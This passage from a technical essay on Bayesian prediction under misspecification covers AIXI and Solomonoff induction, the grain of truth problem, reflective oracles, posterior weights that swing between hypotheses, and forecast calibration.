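AIXI's loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, so after *n* tosses its expected loss exceeds that of forecasting with the coin's true probability by at most a constant plus about half of log₂ *n*. The argument from Solomonoff's theorem then limits the total of AIXI's squared errors to an amount that grows by only about half a bit's worth each time *n* doubles. Forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 therefore become ever rarer, although this argument doesn't prove that they stop.

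AIXI loses the merging of opinions, because *M* never comes to give every future event nearly the same probability as the coin does. Suppose it did after some finite record. Over a long enough run of future tosses, the share of heads almost certainly lies close to the bias, so *M* would put more than half of its probability on shares within a narrow interval around the bias. A program that approximates *M* from below could search for an interval whose probability passes one half, and so compute the bias to any precision, but no program can compute this bias. AIXI therefore predicts the next toss well, but it and the coin still give very different probabilities to some events over the infinite future. Laplace's rule, for example, gives probability zero to the share of heads tending to exactly the true bias, which is certain to happen.

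The coin's uncomputable bias is harmless because the tosses reveal it slowly. After *n* tosses, the bias is known to within about 1/√*n*, or about ½ log₂ *n* binary digits, and the missing hypothesis adds about that many bits to the loss. Other uncomputable worlds are worse. Ryabko considers a source that changes abruptly and often, each time to an arbitrary new distribution, so a predictor has to start learning again after every change. If the data may follow any deterministic sequence, no predictor has a better worst-case average loss than one that gives all symbols equal probability.

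### A world that contains AIXI

An environment that contains a second AIXI is also outside the universal class, and each of the second AIXI's actions can add new uncomputable information to the world. There may be no single program in the class that stays close to such an environment the way Laplace's rule stays close to the coin.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a related difficulty for a single agent. Ordinary AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only what the environment returns. The paper's "joint AIXI" uses *M* to predict the whole history, actions included, as one sequence. One example is a simple environment that copies each action, 0 or 1, back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the probability that *M* gives to the copied bit does not tend to 1.

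This is compatible with the loss bound. The class contains the hypothesis that the actions are fair coin flips and the environment copies them, and *M*'s total loss cannot exceed that hypothesis's by more than a constant. But the total includes the loss on the actions, so *M* can predict some actions better than a coin flip would and then lose that gain by predicting the copies badly.

The failure depends on *M* being a semimeasure, whose probabilities can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling *M*'s probabilities to add up to one makes the forecasts of the copied bits converge, as it does for forecasts in any deterministic environment. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is open. Wyeth and Hutter also choose the harmful actions adversarially, so nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever take them. Rescaling does not generally fix the problem in a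 world with a second AIXI, because the first agent must predict the second's uncomputable actions.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met this problem before AIXI researchers. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and always plays a best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The proof uses the merging of opinions, through which the players come to predict the actual course of play almost correctly. Since they already respond well to their predictions, they end up responding well to each other.

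Priors that meet the condition are hard to find, because a player's best response depends on its whole prior, and the other players' priors must include this response. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the standard small example, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the example, the class of strategies contains, for every time *t*, the strategy that cooperates until *t* or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the strategy that starts defecting only after the other player defects. Against any prior over these strategies, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and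 then to defect forever. This response is in the class, so both players have a grain of truth.

If one adds "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, to the class in the example, the best response to the new mixture may no longer be in the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding the missing response does not solve this problem in general. The other player then has to give that response some weight, which changes that player's mixture and best response, and the new best response may be missing from the first player's class. The class must already contain the best responses to mixtures over its own members.

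The class of all strategies would contain them, but it is uncountable, so a prior can't give most of its members positive weight. For more than twenty years nobody found a large class that worked, and John Nachbar, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that several natural sets of requirements are inconsistent.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which made a solution possible. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary component that a program can query for information it could not compute. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program *T*, an input *x* and a number *p*. The oracle returns 1 if *T* outputs 1 on *x* with probability greater than *p*, and 0 if *T* outputs 0 on *x* with probability greater than 1 − *p*. *T* may flip coins and query the same oracle, even about *T* itself.

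This allows a version of the liar paradox. Suppose *T* asks the oracle whether *T* itself outputs 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always returned 1, *T* would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always returning 0 would fail in the same way. The definition avoids the paradox by allowing the oracle to return either value at random when the probability is exactly *p*, which is one half here. If the oracle returns 0 and 1 with equal probability, *T* outputs 1 exactly half of the time, so the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can meet the conditions for all queries at once.

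A program may also run forever without output, and then its probabilities of printing 0 and 1 add up to less than one. The oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 in any way that keeps its answers consistent, so every program with access to the oracle defines a proper probability distribution. Leike and colleagues use all environments generated by such programs as their hypothesis class, which includes every computable environment.

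The class contains the agents that reason about it. The Bayesian mixture over the class can be computed with the oracle's help, so it belongs to the class. To choose between actions α and β, the agent needs to know which has the higher expected reward under the mixture. Call these values *V*(α) and *V*(β), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

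$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr)$$

and queries the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If α is better the oracle returns 1, if β is better it returns 0, and in a tie the answer may be random, which does no harm. One query therefore yields a best action, and a program with the oracle can carry out the whole optimal strategy. An environment that contains several of these agents is again a program with the oracle, so each agent has a hypothesis in its class that describes the others correctly.

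The random answers also explain how the construction escapes the impossibility theorems. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose each side with equal probability. But a player who maximizes expected reward has no reason to randomize unless both actions have exactly the same value. Foster and Young argued that exact ties have probability zero if the payoffs are changed by small random amounts. The players then choose deterministically, and either they fail to predict each other or they pass up an easy win.

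*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) answers this objection. Its class is countable, so it does not allow for payoffs with arbitrary real disturbances. The oracle can also adjust the probabilities of programs that never halt until the two values in the mixture are exactly equal. This works as a reply to the theorem, but it also shows how much the solution depends on exact ties, which real payoffs would rarely produce.

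Nachbar's theorem fails to apply for another reason. The reflective class violates its condition that for every randomizing strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class takes only actions to which the first gives at least some fixed positive probability. The class contains a strategy that at step *t* queries the oracle about the *t*-th program and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is the *t*-th program for some *t*, and at step *t* it takes an action that this strategy never takes there.

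### What the work of 2025 adds

Reflective oracles are uncomputable, and the first existence proof gave no way of constructing one. In 2016, Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means an algorithm can produce guesses for each query that converge to the oracle's answer, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The algorithm begins with rough answers to a few queries and checks them by running the relevant programs for a few steps. It then adds more queries and makes the answers more precise, backtracking when it finds no consistent extension. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every early choice eventually becomes final.

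The 2016 paper concentrated on players who have to learn what game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues write that it neither fully stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, and they supply the proof. The main new step is constructing a strategy in the class that dominates all the others, as *M* dominates every hypothesis in AIXI's class. A player can use this strategy as its forecast of any opponent. The player's best response to that forecast is also in the class, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies and play approaches an equilibrium. The players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper described this as necessary. When the players do not know the game, the same guarantee fails for ordinary Bayesian players, for reasons related to exploration, but it holds for players that act on hypotheses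 drawn at random from their posterior.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the problem to agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. The agents' hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent. The hypothesis class should contain every computable universe and every universe that combines such agents with a computable environment, and as little else as possible. One of the paper's two solutions adapts reflective oracles. The other introduces a new oracle that answers only whether the agent's own mixture, given the data *x*, assigns the next bit *b* a probability greater than *p*. The mixture ranges over programs that can query this same oracle, so the definition is circular, but the paper proves that a consistent solution exists.

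The new oracle is closer to Solomonoff's *M* in how it treats programs that never halt. Such a program contributes nothing to the mixture's forecasts, whereas a reflective oracle can assign that program's missing probability arbitrarily. But the new oracle restricts agents in two ways that reflective oracles do not. All agents must have the same prior, because the oracle answers queries about only one mixture. They can also plan only a finite number of steps ahead, because a program must fix a limit on its oracle calls before each bit of output.

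A mixture over whole universes also lets an agent learn about other agents from its own actions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can reuse one agent's description for the other. The prior therefore favors universes with similar agents, which makes the agent's actions evidence about what agents like it will do. Ordinary AIXI cannot use its actions this way, because it treats them as inputs from outside the world.

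### What a physical agent would need

Players that use reflective oracles can predict each other only if they all query the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can differ on queries about programs that do not halt and on exact ties. Two agents with different oracles may each have a consistent picture of the world that leaves the other out. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify assuming a common oracle. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption may be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind. The other new oracle requires a similar assumption, that the agents share a prior. This might be plausible for copies of one program but is much less so for agents with separate origins.

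The assumption matters less when the rest of the world is computable. The class contains every computable environment whichever reflective oracle one chooses, so an agent with the oracle has a true hypothesis about a world of ordinary computers, but so does AIXI. The new constructions are needed only when several agents are as powerful as the ideal agent, which no physical agent is.

Limit-computability brings the ideal somewhat closer to practice. Wyeth and Hutter rate the reflective version of AIXI highly because it is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can give an approximate answer at any point and improve it with more time. Nobody has shown this for AIXI itself, whose exact choices may be harder to compute. But Wyeth and Hutter consider unbounded computation a serious limitation of the reflective version too. If an agent stops the algorithm after a day, its answers may be far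 from the final ones and may differ from those of an agent that stops after two days.

A physical agent can have a true hypothesis in a sufficiently simple setting, such as a game with known rules against an opponent from a short list. In the world at large, Demski and Garrabrant's objection about size applies. Enlarging the class with an oracle does not help, because the agent's class is too small for a world that may be entirely computable.

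## Posterior weights that never settle

The first failure on Demski and Garrabrant's list is a posterior that swings between hypotheses forever. When the true environment has positive prior weight, the martingale argument rules this out with probability one. Without a true hypothesis, it can happen with just a fair coin and two hypotheses about its bias, both wrong.

### A random walk between two hypotheses

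Take again the agent that predicts a fair coin with the 0.4 and 0.6 hypotheses, each with a prior weight of one half. Every head multiplies the odds on the 0.4 hypothesis by 0.4/0.6, and every tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.4. If *d* is the number of heads minus the number of tails in the data *x*, then

$$\frac{w(0.4\mid x)}{w(0.6\mid x)}=\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{d}$$

A lead of 12 heads gives the 0.6 hypothesis a posterior weight of 99.2%, and a lead of 12 tails does the same for the 0.4 hypothesis. Each toss of a fair coin moves *d* up or down by one with equal probability, so the logarithm of the odds follows a symmetric random walk. With probability one, *d* reaches every whole number infinitely often. The posterior weight of each hypothesis therefore rises above 99%, and even above 99.9999%, infinitely often.

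The swings become very long. After a million tosses, one side typically leads by about 1,000, which leaves the other hypothesis with a weight of about 10⁻¹⁷⁶. From there, heads and tails have only about a one-half chance of drawing level again within the next 2.2 million tosses. They do draw level eventually, but the average wait is infinite.

Demski uses a coin of this kind in *Radical Probabilism*, a post that argues against treating Bayes' rule as the only rational way to change one's mind. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, both weights return to one half, and the next toss moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, so the weights never converge. The ticket-trading gambler of the martingale argument would therefore profit without limit. Demski argues that a rational agent should notice this pattern and keep its weights near one half. It would then give heads a probability of about one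 half and predict as well as the truth. Bayes' rule can't do this, because it counts the millionth toss as much as the first.

In the post's dialogue, a defender of Bayes' rule replies that the agent is certain the coin is not fair and need not care how it would perform if the coin were fair. The critic answers with Demski and Garrabrant's objection that the real world is too large to be in any agent's prior.

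### Exact ties and near ties

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when the class lacks the truth, the posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. More than one hypothesis may attain this minimum, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior does not converge in any sense among them.

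If one hypothesis fits better than the others, its lead grows at a constant average rate, while chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of observations. With finitely many hypotheses and independent observations, it eventually gets all the weight, so the weights can swing forever only if there is an exact tie. In richer classes, the posterior can fail to settle in another way. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) fitted regression models that assume the same amount of noise everywhere to data whose noise varied. As the data grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with ever more parameters.

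Exact ties may seem too rare to matter, but a near tie can behave like one for a long time. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, first calculated how often the agent with the 0.4 and 0.6 hypotheses remains in doubt:

| Tosses of a fair coin | Chance of a posterior weight between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.272 |
| 10,000 | 0.0876 |
| 100,000 | 0.0277 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0088 |

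At each of these sizes, the posterior is in this range only if the number of heads is within 5 of an even split, which allows 11 possible counts. As the tosses accumulate, the number of heads varies more widely and rarely falls among these 11. The data contain no information in favor of either hypothesis, yet after a million tosses the agent is more than 99% sure of one of them in over 99% of cases.

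Yang and Zhu then replaced the 0.4 hypothesis with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6 and eventually dominates. Over 1,000 tosses, it gains an average of about 11 bits on the 0.6 hypothesis, with a standard deviation of about 17 bits. In 14.8% of datasets of this size, the 0.6 hypothesis has a posterior above 99%. The chance of this stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. The worse hypothesis does not get such a high posterior when both err in the same direction. If the agent compares 0.4 with 0.42, for example, every excess of heads favors 0.42, and the better hypothesis dominates.

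The theory also covers models with adjustable parameters, which are families of hypotheses. Yang and Zhu sort comparisons between equally good models into three types, according to how the posterior behaves in large datasets:

- In a "good" comparison, the posterior is close to the same intermediate value in nearly every dataset. This happens when the models are identical or overlap where they fit best. For example, one model may allow any bias from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other any bias at all. On a fair coin, the posterior of the narrower model tends to 5/6, because its prior is five times as dense around one half.
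- In a "bad" comparison, the posterior keeps varying from one dataset to another, however large they are. This happens when the models do not overlap but their best versions make the same predictions. Suppose the data are measurement errors from an accurate balance, and one model claims an unknown negative bias and the other an unknown positive one. Both fit best with a bias of almost zero. If they assume the right amount of noise, the posterior is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they assume too little noise, extreme values are more likely.
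- In an "ugly" comparison, the posterior is close to 0 in half of the datasets and close to 1 in the other half. This happens when the models are equally wrong and even their best versions make different predictions, as with the 0.4 and 0.6 coins.

Two true models can't produce the ugly type, because their best versions both match the truth and so make the same predictions.

### Confidence in the wrong evolutionary tree

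Researchers use Bayes' rule to infer from DNA how species are related. Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why this method tends to give one family tree a probability close to 100%. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave one tree a posterior probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Such confidence must sometimes be misplaced, because analyses of the same data under different models of evolution can strongly support different trees.

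In the star-tree simulations, one ancestor splits into all its descendant species at once, forming a star-shaped tree. The analysis considers only the three possible trees with successive two-way splits. None deserves more support than the others, so many biologists would expect each to get a third of the weight.

With three species and a correct model of evolution, the star tree is a limiting case of all three trees, in which the branch between the two splits has length zero, so the comparison is of the bad type. It is still bad when positions in the simulated DNA evolve at different speeds but the analysis assumes a single speed, because the best-fitting length of that branch is still zero. With four species and no assumption that evolution runs at a constant rate over time, the same error about speeds makes the best-fitting length slightly positive in all three trees. Their predictions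 then differ, and the comparison becomes ugly. As the sequences get longer, one tree receives nearly all the weight, and chance determines which. Yang and Zhu consider this case the most relevant to real data, where the model of evolution is always somewhat wrong.

They also simulated DNA from a true tree with a very short inner branch, again ignoring the differences in speed in the analysis. The results for 1,000 simulated datasets at each length were:

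| DNA positions | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

So more data can make the method less reliable before making it more reliable. Giving the star tree some prior weight, like adding a fair coin to the two biased ones, removes the star-tree paradox. But biologists may doubt that species ever split in this way, and the results then depend heavily on the prior. Yang and Zhu also respond to the objection that the user is at fault for leaving the truth out of the comparison. They answer that biologists have developed sophisticated models over three decades, and that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method.

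### Many datasets and one growing sequence

These results describe how the posterior varies between datasets of the same size, not whether it keeps swinging as a single dataset grows. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of coins with biases of 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with these two hypotheses will end up certain of 0.4 for half of the coins and certain of 0.6 for the rest, but its posterior for each coin settles on the correct bias.

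With a fair coin, the agent's posterior varies between datasets and swings within each one. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, note that as a dataset grows, the posterior of a misspecified model may move between values near 0 and near 1 forever. The agent's posterior moves between these extremes quickly, so on average it lies between 1% and 99% for only about 18,000 of the first million tosses.

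A posterior can also swing back and forth when the data sequence is fixed. *Radical Probabilism* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. Tails lead by 20 after the second run, heads by 105 after the third and tails by 520 after the fourth. An agent with the 0.4 and 0.6 hypotheses becomes more certain of the wrong one each time.

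Laplace's rule adds every other fixed bias to the class, but this does not help. The rule gives heads a probability of about 5/6 at the end of each long run of heads and about 1/6 at the end of each long run of tails, so it assigns its highest probabilities to the wrong outcome just when the coin changes. The defender of Bayes' rule in the post replies that the prior should then include hypotheses about runs. The critic could find another sequence that defeats the new prior, and Demski leaves open which of them would eventually win. He notes that Solomonoff induction might be immune because it is uncomputable.

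AIXI's universal class includes the hypothesis about powers of five, since a short program prints the sequence. *M*'s total loss on it is at most about the length of that program, and the probability it assigns to the correct continuation tends to 1. The fair coin isn't a lasting problem either, because its hypothesis is also in the class. *M* can fail in the long run only on a sequence that no program prints.

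### A sequence that keeps *M* swinging

Such a sequence exists. Take any finite string *x*, and let it continue with *n* zeros. *M*'s belief that all later symbols will be zeros too is

$$\frac{M(x0^\infty)}{M(x0^n)}$$

where the numerator is the probability that the universal machine prints *x* followed by zeros forever. This probability is positive because some program does exactly that. The denominator is the probability that the machine prints *x* and then at least *n* zeros, which falls toward the numerator as *n* grows. The belief therefore rises toward 1. The same holds for ones.

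We can now construct a sequence that starts with zeros and continues with them until *M* assigns more than 90% probability to only zeros following. It then switches to ones until *M* assigns more than 90% probability to only ones following, and then switches back. The runs keep alternating as the threshold rises toward 100%, for example as 1 − 1/*k* in the *k*-th run. Each run ends because its threshold is below 100%.

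*M*'s posterior probability that the whole sequence contains only finitely many ones then never settles. It is close to 1 at the end of each run of zeros and close to 0 at the end of each run of ones. The sequence contains infinitely many runs of each kind, so *M* assigns a probability close to 1 to a false claim infinitely often. Each switch permanently rules out every program that predicted no further change, so no single program regains its weight after losing it. The combined weight of all programs whose output ends in endless zeros is what rises and falls, as other programs that allow for the latest switch replace those it ruled out.

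The sequence must be uncomputable. If a program printed it, *M* would assign it positive probability, and the argument about endless zeros would apply to this program's output too. The probability *M* assigns to the correct continuation would tend to 1, and its probabilities for the number of ones would converge to the truth. No program prints the constructed sequence because the construction depends on exact values of *M*.

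*M* may still predict the next symbol of such a sequence with low total loss, even though its beliefs about the infinite future never settle. If each run also lasts at least as long as everything before it, which only raises *M*'s confidence further, a million symbols contain about 20 switches. A simple program that predicts the last symbol will repeat, with a confidence that grows as 1 − 1/(*t*+1), loses at most about 20 bits at each switch and another 20 bits on all other symbols together. *M*'s loss exceeds this total of about 420 bits by at most a constant.

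### Belot on Bayesian pride

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) uses sequences of this kind to object to Bayesianism. Bayesian agents are certain that their beliefs will converge to the truth, and Belot argues that this certainty is a form of arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). An agent that must work out a coin's bias, and also whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter, can admit that it may never learn the kind of coin from the tosses. But an agent that sees a number's binary digits one by one and must judge whether the number is rational has to be certain of success, even when failure is the typical outcome.

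Belot uses "typical" in a sense from topology, which he illustrates with a game. Two players take turns extending a string of zeros and ones forever. One wants the infinite sequence to belong to a given set, and the opponent wants to keep it out. If the opponent has a winning strategy, the set is "meager", or negligibly small.

Now let the set contain every sequence on which *M*'s belief that there are only finitely many ones converges to the truth. At each turn, the opponent can add zeros until the belief exceeds 90% and then ones until it falls below 10%. The opponent always wins this way, so the set on which *M* succeeds is meager, although *M* assigns probability 1 to success. The same strategy works against any agent that is open-minded in Belot's sense, meaning that after any finite data, some continuation would raise its belief to at least one half and another would lower it below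 one half.

An agent can avoid this problem by being less open-minded. One that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip assigns probability zero to the sequence having only finitely many ones, and never changes its mind. It is wrong only on sequences that end in endless zeros, which are negligible in Belot's sense too. *M* can't do this, because its class contains the programs that print those sequences. Zaffora Blando points out in *Pride and Probability* (2024) that no prior can be open-minded about every event, so agents that meet Belot's requirement are also closed-minded about something.

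Simon Huttegger, quoted by Zaffora Blando, replies that topology deals with closeness and limits while probability deals with rational degrees of belief, and he sees no reason why a set that is small in one sense should be small in the other. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, add that Belot's standard is self-defeating because it demands extreme prior beliefs about long-run frequencies. In the game, the opponent can keep the share of ones from tending to any limit by adding ever longer runs, so an agent that took topology as its guide would have to be certain from the start that the share never settles. Other philosophers have answered Belot by changing the Bayesian framework, for example by allowing imprecise probabilities or weakening the rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities.

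Zaffora Blando asks instead which questions lead to this kind of failure. If finite data can determine a quantity to any desired precision, an agent that gives every finite string positive probability will converge to the true value on every sequence. Once the data have narrowed the quantity to a small interval, the agent's estimate must also lie in that interval, because it is an average over the remaining possibilities. *M* gives every finite string positive probability, so it succeeds on all such questions, including whether the thousandth symbol is a one. She also finds several broader classes of questions where success is typical in Belot's sense, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which failure is typical.

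The replies weaken the charge of irrationality, but the sequences on which *M* fails still exist. For AIXI, it matters more whether the world could produce one. A computable world can't, and producing one by this construction requires computing *M*'s beliefs exactly, which no physical opponent could do. These limits don't protect an agent with a small hypothesis class, because an ordinary fair coin can make its posterior weights oscillate forever.

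### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller propose BayesBag as a remedy for small classes. The method draws a new dataset from the original observations at random with replacement and computes the posterior from it. It repeats both steps about 100 times and averages the results to get the bagged posterior. Their later *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) motivates this method with Jeffrey conditionalization, a generalization of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence that *Radical Probabilism* also discusses.

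If 1,000 tosses of the fair coin produced 520 heads, the ordinary posterior weight of the 0.6 hypothesis would be above 99.99999%. In resampled datasets of 1,000 tosses, heads would outnumber tails only about nine times in ten, so the bagged weight would be about 90%. With resampled datasets of 178 tosses, the bagged weight would be about 70%.

Huggins and Miller prove that when two misspecified models fit equally well, the bagged posterior probability of each model does not collapse to 0 or 1. If the resampled datasets are as large as the original, this probability tends to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across original datasets. If the size of the resampled datasets grows more slowly than *N* but faster than its square root, the probability converges to one half. An agent that averaged the 0.4 and 0.6 hypotheses with these weights would give heads a probability near one half, which is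 correct. In their example of a near tie, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favors the worse model in about 1 of 50 datasets, while the bagged posterior gives that model more than 90% in only about 7 of 100,000.

The size of the resampled datasets also affects how the weight swings within one sequence. With full-sized resampling, the bagged weight depends on the lead of heads divided by the square root of the number of tosses. This ratio never settles, so the weight still wanders forever, though more slowly. Smaller resampled datasets stop the wandering for the fair coin. Huggins and Miller recommend a default size of *N* to the power 0.95, or about 700 for 1,000 observations, and *N* to the power 0.75 when the models fit badly and data are plentiful.

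BayesBag requires roughly 100 times as much computation, although the posteriors can be computed in parallel. When one of the models is true, it keeps the weights slightly farther from 0 and 1 than necessary. The theorems also assume independent observations from a fixed distribution. Random resampling discards the order of the data, so it would not help with the coin that lands in runs whose lengths are powers of five. At the end of each long run, about five sixths of the tosses show the same side, and nearly every resampled dataset favors the same wrong hypothesis. An agent like AIXI has a single history in which order matters, because later observations can depend on earlier actions. The proof of the loss bound would also not apply to an agent that predicted with bagged weights, because the proof requires the weights to follow Bayes' rule.

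## Forecasts that do not match frequencies

An agent whose posterior weights have settled can still give probabilities that do not match how often events occur. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it gives rain a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a Bayesian agent may not be calibrated when no hypothesis in its class is true. This can happen with just two biased coins. AIXI can also be miscalibrated, but in a way that no computable check would detect.

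### Bins and selection rules

Forecasters may rarely give the same probability of rain twice, so statisticians often sort forecasts into bins, such as 65% to 75%. They then compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of rain on those days. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) measures the overall error as the average distance between forecasts and frequencies over all days. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 100 days, of which 60 are rainy, and 20% on 300 other days, of which 60 are rainy. The error is 10 percentage points on a quarter of the days and zero on the rest, which averages to 2.5 points.

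Calibration within bins is a weak requirement. If rainy and dry days alternate strictly, a constant forecast of 50% meets it and is useless. A stricter test uses selection rules. A selection rule decides each day, from the data so far and that day's forecast, whether to include the day in the test. The rule "include the days that follow a rainy day" exposes the constant forecast at once, because none of those days is rainy. Write *s*ₜ = 1 if the rule includes day *t* and 0 otherwise. The forecaster is calibrated with respect to the rule if

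$$\frac{\sum_{t\le n} s_t\,(y_t-p_t)}{\sum_{t\le n} s_t}\;\to\;0$$

whenever the rule includes infinitely many days. A bin is the special case in which *s*ₜ depends only on the forecast. The rule may not depend on *y*ₜ itself, since a rule that included only the rainy days would make every forecaster fail.

Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, distinguishes a very strong standard of calibration from a very weak one. A forecaster is computably calibrated if it passes the test for every computable selection rule. It is high-low calibrated if it passes for just two rules, one selecting the days with a forecast of at least 50% and the other selecting the remaining days. Almost any interesting notion of calibration implies high-low calibration.

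### Dawid's theorem and its limits

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a Bayesian forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast is certain of being calibrated under any selection rule. The forecaster only has to be coherent, meaning that its probabilities obey the laws of probability theory.

The proof is another martingale argument. The difference between outcome and forecast has an expected value of zero on every day under the forecaster's own probabilities, whatever happened before. Suppose we divide the difference on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3, and so on, and keep a running sum. The variance of each difference is at most 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the expected square of the sum never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. The martingale theorem then implies that the sum converges with probability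 one. If the forecasts stayed 10 percentage points too low on average, the terms would average about 0.1/*n* and the sum would grow without limit. The average difference must therefore tend to zero.

This certainty holds under the forecaster's own probability distribution. Like any event of probability one, it carries over to the real world if the true environment has positive prior weight. Dawid makes the same point about statistical models, whose forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated if the model includes the true distribution and the prior does not exclude it.

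When the agent predicts a fair coin with the 0.4 and 0.6 hypotheses, one hypothesis has nearly all the weight most of the time, so the agent's forecast for heads is usually within 0.002 of either 0.4 or 0.6. Heads come up half of the time in both cases. However many tosses it has seen, the agent assigns probability zero to this mismatch lasting forever. Its calibration error tends to 10 percentage points, which accounts for its loss of 0.029 bits per toss relative to forecasting the true probability.

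Dawid shows that a coherent forecaster cannot use this record to correct its forecasts. If rain followed only 20% of its 30% forecasts, it cannot for that reason say 20% the next time it would have said 30%. Suppose the forecaster names a temperature each day that it thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. Under its own probabilities, the results are then independent, and "above" and "below" are equally likely each day. Even if the maximum is above its figure on 80% of days for many years, it must still give "above" a 50% chance tomorrow. The record is not new evidence against that forecast, because the forecaster already took it into account when choosing tomorrow's figure.

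Dawid found this hard to accept, because long-run miscalibration is a real possibility that any sensible forecaster would take seriously, yet a coherent forecaster must give it probability zero. This conflicts with Cromwell's rule that nothing that might happen should have probability zero. He recommended treating one's own probabilities as tentatively as those of a computer program for medical diagnosis, which its users modify or discard when its predictions go wrong. He admitted that this would be incoherent and that nothing guarantees it would work better.

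Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment published with the paper, that a complete prior specifies how to respond to every possible record, so the forecaster has no reason to change anything later. He added that no finite record can refute a claim about an infinite future, and that nobody could write down such a prior. His reply defends coherence but not the forecasts. The agent with two biased coins also has a response to every record, yet after a long run of evenly mixed tosses it still forecasts 40% or 60%.

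### When low loss forces calibration

The loss bound can prevent miscalibration in some classes. Suppose an agent assigns 70% probability to an event on many occasions and the event happens on half of them. Its log loss on these occasions averages 1.126 bits, whereas a forecast of 50% would give a loss of exactly 1 bit. A corrected forecaster that assigns 50% on these occasions and copies the agent on all others therefore has an average loss about 0.126 bits lower on each of them. If this forecaster is in the agent's class with a prior weight of 1/1024, the agent's regret against it can never exceed 10 bits, so the agent can make this mistake on only about 80 occasions.

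More generally, let *f* be the frequency of the event on the *n* occasions when the agent says *p*, and let *w* be the prior weight of the forecaster that says *f* instead. Then

$$n\left[f\log_2\frac{f}{p}+(1-f)\log_2\frac{1-f}{1-p}\right]\;\le\;-\log_2 w$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between two coins with biases *f* and *p*. With a weight of 1/1024 and 10,000 such occasions, *f* and *p* can differ by at most about 2 percentage points. Nobody knows *f* in advance, but the class could include a corrected forecaster for each of many possible values. It could also include one that always uses the frequency observed so far, which would add a few bits to the bound.

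The argument assumes only that the class contains corrected versions of the agent's own forecasts, not that any hypothesis is true. The class of two biased coins lacks these corrected versions. Adding the fair coin would fix this failure, but in general, adding a corrected version of the mixture produces a new mixture with different forecasts, and the class would then need a corrected version of the new mixture too.

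For AIXI, the obstacle is that *M* is uncomputable. To correct *M*'s forecasts in a given bin, a program must determine whether *M*'s exact forecast falls in that bin, which may be impossible. AIXI's class therefore need not contain the corrected version of *M*, even though it contains a corrected version of every computable forecaster.

### Oakes's impossibility argument

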